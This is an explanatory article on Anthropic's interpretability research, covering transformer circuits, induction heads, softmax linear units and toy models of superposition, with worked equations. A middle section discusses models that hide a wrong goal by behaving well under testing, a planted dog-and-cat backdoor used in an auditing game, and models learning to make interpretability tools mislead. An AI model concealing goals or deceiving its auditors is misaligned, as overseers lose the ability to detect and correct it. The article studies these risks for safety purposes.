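# Anthropic's interpretability research: from neurons and circuits to dictionary learning and attribution graphs

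## What the program set out to read inside a language model

Anthropic builds the Claude language models, and its interpretability team studies how such models work internally, a field called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program's machine instructions back into source code that a person can read.

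The work is necessary because nobody writes a language model line by line. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm. Training then sets billions of numbers, the model's weights, through small adjustments that make its outputs score better. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah likes to say such systems are "grown more than they are built". Olah said in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that no human can write a program that classifies images or translates text really well, yet training produces one. Its developers can print out every number in it, but they lack an account of what the numbers do.

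Olah had worked on that question for years before Anthropic existed. He spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualise image-recognition networks, then led OpenAI's interpretability team, called Clarity. He also helped found Distill, an online journal that specialised in clear explanation and interactive diagrams. His group's main series there, the Circuits thread, ran from March 2020 to April 2021 and dealt with vision models. At the end of 2020 he left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Distill went on hiatus, so the new team set up its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and published its first paper there in December 2021. The site's statement of purpose opens with the question of whether anyone can reverse engineer transformer language models into computer programs that humans understand.

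### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

A transformer, the type of neural network behind Claude, GPT-3 and most other current language models, predicts the next piece of a text. In 2023 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind traced prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", each preceded by a worked example about golf, through Pythia 2.8B, a small model with 2.8 billion weights. Their experiments cover a good part of the path from prompt to prediction.

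The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table called the embedding gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). The model then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

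At the outset the vector at "Jordan" contains nothing about "Michael", and plenty of people share the surname. Attention heads supply the missing piece. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head moves information from one position to another. For position *i*, a head gives every position *j* up to and including *i* a weight A_ij, with the weights adding up to one. It then adds this vector to the stream at *i*:

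W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the stream at position *j*. The learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head picks up and how it writes the result. A different pair of matrices produces the weights A_ij by comparing the two positions. A researcher can therefore study where a head reads from separately from what it carries. In Pythia, heads in the first two layers move information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". For athletes with two-token names, the DeepMind team could replace this whole stage with the sum of a first-name vector, a surname vector and a constant, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

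The MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") handle each position separately. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, work through an idealised case. Suppose that one direction in the vector space, M, stands for the first name Michael, another, J, for the surname Jordan, and a third, B, for basketball. One neuron of the MLP layer could then compute

ReLU((M + J) · x − 1)

where x is the incoming vector, the dot product measures how far x points along M and J, and the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If x contains both names, the dot product is 2 and the neuron outputs 1. Michael Phelps scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does anyone called Alexis Jordan. The neuron works as an AND gate. A second matrix then adds B to the stream in proportion to the neuron's output. GPT-3 has just under 50,000 such neurons in each of its 96 layers.

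Sanderson and Sun point out that in real models a single neuron very rarely stands for one clean thing, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In Pythia, the lookup runs through five MLP layers, 2 to 6. By the end of layer 6, the DeepMind team could read the correct sport from the vector at the surname for about 90% of athletes. Accuracy dropped only a little when the team gave the model a bare name, so the model does most of this lookup whether or not the prompt asks about sport.

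The model makes its prediction at the last position, the word "of", so information about the sport has to reach that position. In Pythia, a single attention head in layer 16 moves much of it there from the athlete's surname. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes some heads that extract facts about the person regardless of the question, and others that respond to "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports without favouring the right one. Both kinds of head raise the score for basketball, and their contributions add together in the residual stream.

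Finally, the unembedding matrix converts the last vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, and "basketball" gets the highest probability.

The DeepMind team checked its account by simplifying the model. At the surname, it replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a three-way readout built from the weights of that one attention head and the unembedding. Across 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, a small drop for such a large cut. The starting accuracy was 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom the model already put more than half its probability on the right sport. The team concedes that this filter may have let in some lucky guesses. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations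 in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports the same broad order of events in GPT-2, where the early and middle layers add information at the subject's position and attention from the last position then extracts the requested attribute.

### Why a direction can stand for a concept

An activation is the set of numbers at one point inside a network while it processes an input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Activations are vectors because a layer's output is an ordered list of numbers, and a list of *n* numbers defines a point, or an arrow, in *n*-dimensional space.

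A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the Distill thread, defines a feature more strictly as a scalar function of the input, which means a single number that depends on what the network receives. In a meaningful feature, that number tracks something a person can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues also claim that features correspond to directions in activation space. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron.

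The arithmetic of the network gives some reason to expect this. A neuron in an MLP layer has access to the incoming vector only through a weighted sum, which is to say a dot product with its own weights. If a concept lies along a direction, one neuron can pick it up in one step. Layers also write by addition, so a layer can put "basketball" into the stream and leave the "Michael" and "Jordan" parts as they were, provided the directions are close to perpendicular. In the residual stream there is a further consideration. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix to match and get a model with identical behaviour, so the individual coordinates of the stream ought to have no special meaning. (In March 2023 Anthropic reported that in trained models some of them do have special significance after all, and provisionally blamed a quirk of Adam, a standard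 training algorithm.)

Olah and colleagues called their claim speculative. The sports experiment is decent evidence for it in one case, because the readout that sorted athletes with 98% accuracy consisted of three directions taken from the model's weights. This doesn't show that everything a model represents takes this form, and much of Anthropic's later work depends on the assumption that most of it does.

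A circuit is a set of connected features, neurons or attention heads that together carry out one computation. The path from "Michael" and "Jordan" through the MLP lookup to the head in layer 16 is a circuit. Olah and colleagues valued circuits because claims about them are easy to prove wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

Steering applies the same test to activations. A researcher raises, lowers or swaps a feature partway through the computation, lets the rest run and observes how the output changes. Without this step, the researcher can't rule out that a direction that lines up with basketball players is a by-product that no later layer uses. The DeepMind team ran a related check on whole components. It took a head's output on a prompt about an athlete from another sport, substituted it into the original run and measured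 how much the gap between the two sports' logits changed. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration of steering, Golden Gate Claude, the team turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### What testing leaves open

All this would be worth knowing for its scientific value alone, and Olah has said that he is probably driven more by aesthetics than by optimism. But an AI company funds this research more for safety than for scientific interest.

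Training scores a model on its outputs, so two internal mechanisms that give the same outputs on the training data earn the same score, even if the developers intended only one of them. A model might learn to be helpful, or it might learn some other goal that calls for helpful behaviour in every situation that came up during training. Inner alignment is the question of whether a model learned the goals its developers intended.

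More testing narrows the gap but cannot close it, since testers can try only the inputs they think of. A capable model with the wrong goal is even harder to test, because behaving well during tests could serve that goal. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but it is obviously poor evidence.

An exercise that Olah's team used at OpenAI shows what examining a model's internals could add to testing its behaviour. One researcher secretly alters an image classifier, for instance so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as "rifle". A tester who tries dogs, then cats, then ten thousand other pictures may find nothing wrong. But the alteration is in the weights, and someone who could read them would find a connection from dogs and cats to rifles without needing to test the right picture. The same reasoning applies to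 a language model with a hidden goal if researchers can recognise a goal in the weights or activations, though a goal is much harder to identify than a rifle label.

### Olah's 2019 case for an audit

The exercise comes from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a November 2019 post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. He wrote it after long conversations with Olah, who replied that it was a pretty accurate description of his views. The post lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance, starting with auditing. Before releasing a system, developers would use all their interpretability tools to check what it had learned. If they found a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they would discard the system and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, a golf term for a free second shot. Ideally, developers would run these checks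 throughout development to catch problems in weaker systems first. The team measured its progress with the secret-alteration exercise, which it called the auditing game. The auditor had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

The second use was deliberate design, in which engineers would improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error. The third was feedback during training on how a model reaches its answers, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already recognized that a model under pressure to look right when inspected with the tools may learn to make the tools give misleading results. The last was what Olah's circle called microscope AI, a model that people would never let act in the world and would study only to find out what it had learned. Olah thought it was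 unlikely to compete with AI that acts.

According to evhub, auditing offers a second chance, or "mulligan", as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools. Auditing is therefore useful against a model that picked up the wrong goal by accident and does nothing to hide it, but much weaker against a model that behaves well because someone is watching, the kind that worries people most.

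Unlike many colleagues, Olah thought very strong interpretability was possible. He pictured a reverse compiler that would turn a network into readable code that was faithful to the network, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. This would take a great deal of labour, up to inspecting every neuron. That ambition returned in 2022 as the plan to list every feature. He also expected the work to get easier for a while as models improved, because better vision models seemed to have crisper concepts than weak ones. Somewhere past human level, he expected it to get harder again as the concepts became alien.

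Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked what "faithful" could mean here. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah, answered that a readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting final accuracy. That standard is demanding, but it may be the wrong one for an audit, because a readable copy that left out the dog-and-cat rule would lose almost no accuracy on ordinary pictures.

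Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, thought the strongest objection concerned feasibility. Olah's team had since published findings about how a vision model worked internally, but they had inspected its weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that method to scale. Olah agreed in the 2021 interview that this concern was reasonable. He estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

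By then he was describing his hopes as a series of fallbacks. At best, researchers would understand a powerful system completely and could be confident that nothing unsafe was going on in it. Failing that, they might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at a given moment. Failing even that, they would catch some problems with some probability, which would still allow a second attempt and give society an idea of how common such problems are. Anthropic's first paper on transformers, published a few months later, was far from any of these goals. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They had had much less success with MLP layers, which in Pythia link an athlete's name to a sport, and they called the omission a major weakness.

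## Circuits made of neurons and attention heads

Olah's group did most of its early circuit work on one image classifier, InceptionV1. *Zoom In* summarizes the group's beliefs in three claims: that features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of a neural network, that people can understand the circuits connecting them, and that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks, a claim known as universality. Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mention his error because they thought a bold claim was worth making even if it might turn out to be wrong.

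Although the first claim speaks of directions, the group usually worked with single neurons. In InceptionV1 that was often good enough.

### Curve detectors

The main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

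Four kinds of evidence come from varying the input. The group adjusted an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, which produced a picture of curves. This is causal evidence, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the neuron's output. The ordinary photographs that made a neuron fire most strongly contained clean curves at the expected angle, while those that produced moderate responses had rougher curves or slightly wrong angles. The group also drew artificial curves and plotted the neuron's response against their orientation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the series, describes this standard neuroscience method as a tuning curve. Straight lines and sharp corners produced only weak responses. Finally, when the group rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the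 family began to fire.

The other three kinds come from the weights. InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every place in an image, and a 5 × 5 grid connects each simple curve detector in an earlier layer to each full curve detector. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short tangent curves along its own arc. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the arc are negative. In the next layer, the neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect.

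As a last test, the group built an artificial version of the circuit for *Curve Circuits* (2021), setting every weight by hand using only its understanding of the algorithm. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a small version of Gabriel Goh's replacement test for whether an interpretation is faithful.

The seven arguments don't rule out that the neurons might also respond to something else in rare cases, and Olah and colleagues saw many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. But *Curve Detectors* concludes that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function, because their weak responses to edges and angles follow from the way the network detects curves. The evidence for this one family, which took several articles to present, is about as good as interpretability evidence gets.

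The approach also worked on some more complex concepts. InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and one circuit across four layers detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other and end in neurons that respond to either direction. This organization surprised the group, because the network could have just detected eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

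Universality had much weaker support. The group had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four image models, including AlexNet and VGG19, but called this evidence anecdotal. Universality matters because, if it is false, researchers have to mostly start over with each new model. Olah and colleagues write that researchers would then have to pick a few important models and hope those stop changing every year.

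Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in a late layer responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and images optimised to activate it show whiskers, fur and shiny metal with nothing in common. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Training even seemed to favour this mixing, since one layer contains a dedicated car detector, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The group called this superposition and guessed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

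### Attention heads as tables of tokens

Image networks like InceptionV1 have no attention heads, so the team at Anthropic needed a new method for transformers. The attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied become linear when their attention patterns are held fixed. Researchers can then multiply the models' matrices together to relate input tokens directly to output tokens, without the intermediate vectors.

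With no layers at all, the model multiplies the embedding matrix W_E by the unembedding matrix W_U. It can predict the next token only from the current one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, the scores for the next token at position *i* become

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

where t_j represents the token at position *j* and *h* runs over the heads. The first term is the "Barack Obama" path. Each of the others belongs to one head and has two parts.

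The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head attends to. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns the results into the attention weights A^h_ij. Multiplied out, the QK circuit is a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly one attends to the other. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") is the product in brackets above, and it determines how much each attended token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token.

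Together the two tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", a head might raise the score of "mind". The split between the two circuits also explains a type of error. The QK circuit handles the pair "keep" and "in", and the OV circuit handles "keep" and "mind", but nothing in the head handles all three words at once. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay". The team found many such errors by reading the tables.

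The team estimated that 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model did something simpler, copying tokens from earlier in the text. It based this on the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. Positive eigenvalues mean that groups of tokens raise their own scores, but the team warned that they don't strictly prove copying.

Elhage and colleagues write that no mystery remained about this model's algorithm, but that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding the model to understanding a large database, where one knows what a query does but cannot hold the contents in mind.

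### An induction head, step by step

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first wrote to the residual stream, which the team calls composition. An earlier head can change a later head's queries or keys, which affects where the later head attends, or its values, which affects what information it moves. In the two-layer model the team studied, the important case was an earlier head changing a later head's keys. This produces what the team named an induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared once in the text.

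Take a text in which token A stands at position 5, B at position 6, and A again at position 20.

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" at position 6 attends one place back. It copies information about A from position 5 and adds it to the stream at position 6, which now contains both B and a record that A came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 20 from the current token, A.
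3. The head computes its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The key at each position therefore describes the token before it. The key at position 6 describes A and matches the query, so most of the head's attention goes to position 6.
4. The OV circuit copies the token at that position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

The match between positions *i* and *j* is roughly t_i · W t_(j−1), where the matrix W gives large values when the two tokens are the same. The mechanism depends on the shift from *j* to *j* − 1, which a one-layer model can't make because its key at position 6, for example, has no information about the token at position 5. When there is no earlier A, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

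To test the account, Elhage and colleagues fed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The heads attended to the predicted positions, even though knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens. This is good evidence that the heads run a general procedure.

Even for this small model, with two layers and no MLPs, the original wiring diagram missed some connections because of a bug in the team's software. In the correction the team later published, two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism stayed the same.

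### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

Language models predict better as a text goes on because they can use what came earlier. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They studied 34 transformers during training and removed individual heads in more than 50,000 trials.

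Larger models contain MLP layers, so the team could no longer find induction heads by multiplying out the weights, and defined them by behaviour instead. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one and raise that token's score. The team measured in-context learning as the drop in the model's loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats.

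This gap grew suddenly. Before a model had been trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the gap was under 0.15 nats. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, which means the model gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. It then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Induction heads formed while the gap was growing. One-layer models, which can't form them, never developed much in-context learning.

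The team also looked at single words in the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the sudden change, a model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", so an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

Timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, because models may be learning to combine layers in general at that point, with induction heads as just one result. So Olsson and colleagues trained "smeared key" models, in which each head's key is a learned mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions. This provides the one-position shift that would otherwise require a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This shows that the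 induction mechanism is enough to produce the jump, though a large model could still use other mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from deleting heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the team deleted the induction heads. Deleting them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but that result is harder to interpret because some in-context learning may depend on attention and MLP layers working together. The team had no deletion results for the full-scale models. It also had as few as 15 snapshots of their training, so the match in timing is weaker evidence for those models.

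Olsson and colleagues did find suggestive examples in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. One head that copies random text also attends to the matching word in the other language when the model translates a sentence. Another works on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. This head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, compared with about a quarter if its attention were spread evenly. The team suggests that such heads apply the same matching rule to more abstract features. But the translation head fits the definition only loosely, with a copying score of 0.20 compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally, and the team could not reverse engineer either example.

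The paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. These ratings seem about right, though the last may be generous, since the evidence for large models is mainly that they resemble the small ones in going through the same sudden change and forming the same heads. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a later study, still calls the shared timing an "interesting coincidence" and says researchers knew little about why the heads appear so abruptly.

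### The unreadable neurons

Attention heads were easier to understand than MLP layers. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that one could understand less than a third of a model from attention alone. The multiplication trick does not work on an MLP layer because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input. Researchers would have to work out what each neuron stands for, as they had done in InceptionV1.

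The team found it very hard to form any hypothesis about most MLP neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Studying individual MLP neurons had looked promising for two reasons. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately gives features some tendency to align with neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

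Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to fix the problem by changing the model. Many transformers of the time used a function called GeLU in their neurons, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. The team replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where the softmax runs across the neurons of the layer, so that large values suppress small ones. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) comes out as roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron survives, since (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while one spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. The idea was to make it costly for the model to spread a feature over many neurons.

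Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a whole vector to a standard size, after SoLU. In randomised, blinded tests on the models with LayerNorm added, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary transformers. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

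A quick hypothesis is much weaker evidence than the seven arguments for curve detectors, so the 60% counts neurons that look interpretable at first inspection. Still, the result gave the team its first real view of what MLP layers contain. Early layers often combine tokens into meanings, such as when a word spans several tokens. Middle layers contain more abstract features, and late layers convert abstract concepts back into tokens.

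The trouble lies in the repair. Softmax divides every value in the layer by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the values share. The rest of the network therefore receives the same result as if the division had never happened:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The researchers, however, examined the neurons before the LayerNorm. A feature spread thinly over many neurons looks negligible at that point, but the LayerNorm then scales it back up for later layers to use. Elhage and colleagues came to believe this explains at least part of the recovered performance. They report theoretical and experimental signs that SoLU made some features easier to read while hiding others that were already hard to read. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition, since a model that performs worse when it can't spread its features, and recovers when it can, presumably needs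 to spread them.

The team considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more neurons than before. The tradeoff looks worse for the kind of audit Olah had described in 2019, because a dangerous feature could be among the hidden features. The alternative was to leave the architecture alone and separate the mixed features after training, which the team expected to be harder.

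## Superposition: more features than neurons

The SoLU experiments gave only indirect evidence that models spread features over many neurons, because nobody has a list of the features a real language model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks on artificial data. They chose the features themselves, so they could check directly whether a network stored more features than it had dimensions.

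Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions. It is different from polysemanticity, which means that a neuron responds to unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats superposition as only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. For example, if a layer has two neurons and two features, and the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons will respond to both features even though the layer has a full dimension for each. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, as in the residual stream.

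### A network with a known list of features

The toy network receives a vector x with *n* entries, one for each feature. In a language model, a feature might be a mention of a particular famous person. The network compresses the *n* values into *m* hidden numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original values:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature *i* in the hidden space. When several features are active, h is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover feature *i*, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i, adds a bias b_i and sets negative results to zero.

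Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature *i*, since some features matter more than others for a model's predictions. Each x_i is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is convenient to write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active.

These data are built on the assumption that most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues give a good reason to believe this of language models, which contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors. Such people presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

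In one experiment the team used 20 features and five hidden dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, always stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones along non-perpendicular directions, starting with the less important ones.

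### Two features in one dimension

A case small enough to solve by hand shows why. Take two equally important features and a single hidden dimension.

The network could keep the first feature and give up on the second, with W = [1, 0]. It then recovers x₁ perfectly. Its best guess for x₂ is the average value, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is the variance of x₂, so this choice costs

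p/3 − p²/4

The network could instead store both features, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The hidden number is then x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the hidden number is 0.8 and the network returns 0.8 and 0, which is correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.3, the network returns 0.5 and 0, so each output is off by 0.3.

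In general each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6, so the two outputs together cost 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which makes the expected cost

p²/3

Sharing a dimension gives a lower loss than keeping only one feature whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0160 for keeping one feature and about 0.0008 for sharing, roughly a nineteenth as much. At p = 0.9 the order reverses, with losses of about 0.10 and 0.27. An omitted feature causes an error nearly every time it appears, while two features that share a dimension cause errors only when they appear together, which happens with probability p², much less than p when p is small.

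The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a first feature of 0.8 would produce a false reading of −0.8 for the second. Even with the best biases, W = [1, −1] would have twice the loss of keeping one feature, for any p. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

The same reasoning extends to larger networks. If only feature *i* is active, the loss is

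I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ_(j≠i) I_j ReLU((W_j · W_i) x_i + b_j)²

The first term, which the team calls the feature benefit, falls as the network learns to represent feature *i*. The second term is interference, the false signal that feature *i* produces on all the others. When features are very sparse, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the total loss, so these two terms largely determine what the network learns. If W_j · W_i is negative, the ReLU removes the false signal, so the overlap doesn't add to the loss. A slightly negative bias also removes the false signal from small positive overlaps, but it slightly weakens true signals unless the weights grow to compensate.

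### Sharp transitions and fractions of a dimension

The team trained networks with two features and one dimension to see when a network changes from one solution to another. They tested a grid of settings, varying the sparsity and making the second feature from a tenth to ten times as important as the first. Depending on the settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored it together with the first, or used the whole dimension for it, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Exact calculations for the candidate solutions matched these results.

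The worked example shows where such a boundary comes from. If the second feature has importance I, with I no greater than 1, sharing beats dropping it when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

This gives 4/7 for equal importance and 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important. At the boundary the two losses are equal, but the best W jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1] instead of rotating gradually. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

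With more dimensions there are many ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up how strongly all features, including this one, project onto its direction. For two opposite features of length one, the result is 1/(1 + 1), or ½. In a triangle, each direction is 120 degrees from the other two and the squared overlaps are ¼ each, giving 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔.

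| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

The trained features clustered at these fractions, and opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which concerns how repelling electric charges settle on a sphere. This is because, under simple assumptions, the interference term acts like a repulsion between points on a sphere.

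The regular shapes depend on all the features being alike. When the team made one of five features more frequent, the other four moved away from it and the pentagon stretched. If there was room, the networks gave perpendicular directions to features that usually occur together. With less room, they placed these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one. Features that rarely occur together tended to overlap, often pointing in opposite directions. So superposition does not group features at random, which is relevant to the later dispute over cats and cars.

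### Computing with shared neurons

The hidden layer in these experiments has no activation function, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer. To study neurons, the team added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, and features then lined up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron had a single meaning when features were dense, and more neurons became polysemantic as features became sparser. One network could contain both kinds of neuron, as InceptionV1 does.

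The paper acknowledges a flaw in this version. The task was still to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU did nothing useful, and the networks learned to avoid its effect where possible, for instance through large positive biases.

The team therefore chose a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of every input. Active inputs now ranged from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an ordinary solution uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The team then trained networks with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features in the ordinary way. With dense features, each neuron represented a single feature. When the features were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations of their absolute values.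 This is computation in superposition, whereas the earlier networks had only stored and recovered features.

It is harder to measure how much extra computation superposition allows. Making features sparser increases superposition but also changes the task, so researchers cannot compare the losses of networks with different amounts of superposition.

One trick the networks used, which the team calls asymmetric superposition, is easy to follow with numbers. A neuron computes

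h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, h is 2. The first output receives the correct value of 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. When x₂ is −1 and x₁ is 0, h is ½. The second output now receives the correct value of 1, and the first receives a false signal of only ¼. Nearly all the interference therefore runs in one direction. A different neuron deals with it by responding to x₁ and strongly inhibiting the second output, which turns the false 4 into a negative number that the final ReLU removes.

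The two features in this circuit are unrelated, and the strong negative connection from the first to the second exists only to cancel interference from a shared neuron. Somebody tracing the circuit neuron by neuron could reasonably read that connection as a sign that the first feature counts as evidence against the second. If real MLP layers do the same thing, some of the weights in a neuron-based circuit reflect how the network packs its features more than what it computes with them.

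At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the primary feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mixture. A researcher who looks only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly could easily conclude that it represents only one feature. According to the paper, this matches earlier findings on language models, in which neurons often looked interpretable at their strongest activations but responded to other things at weaker ones.

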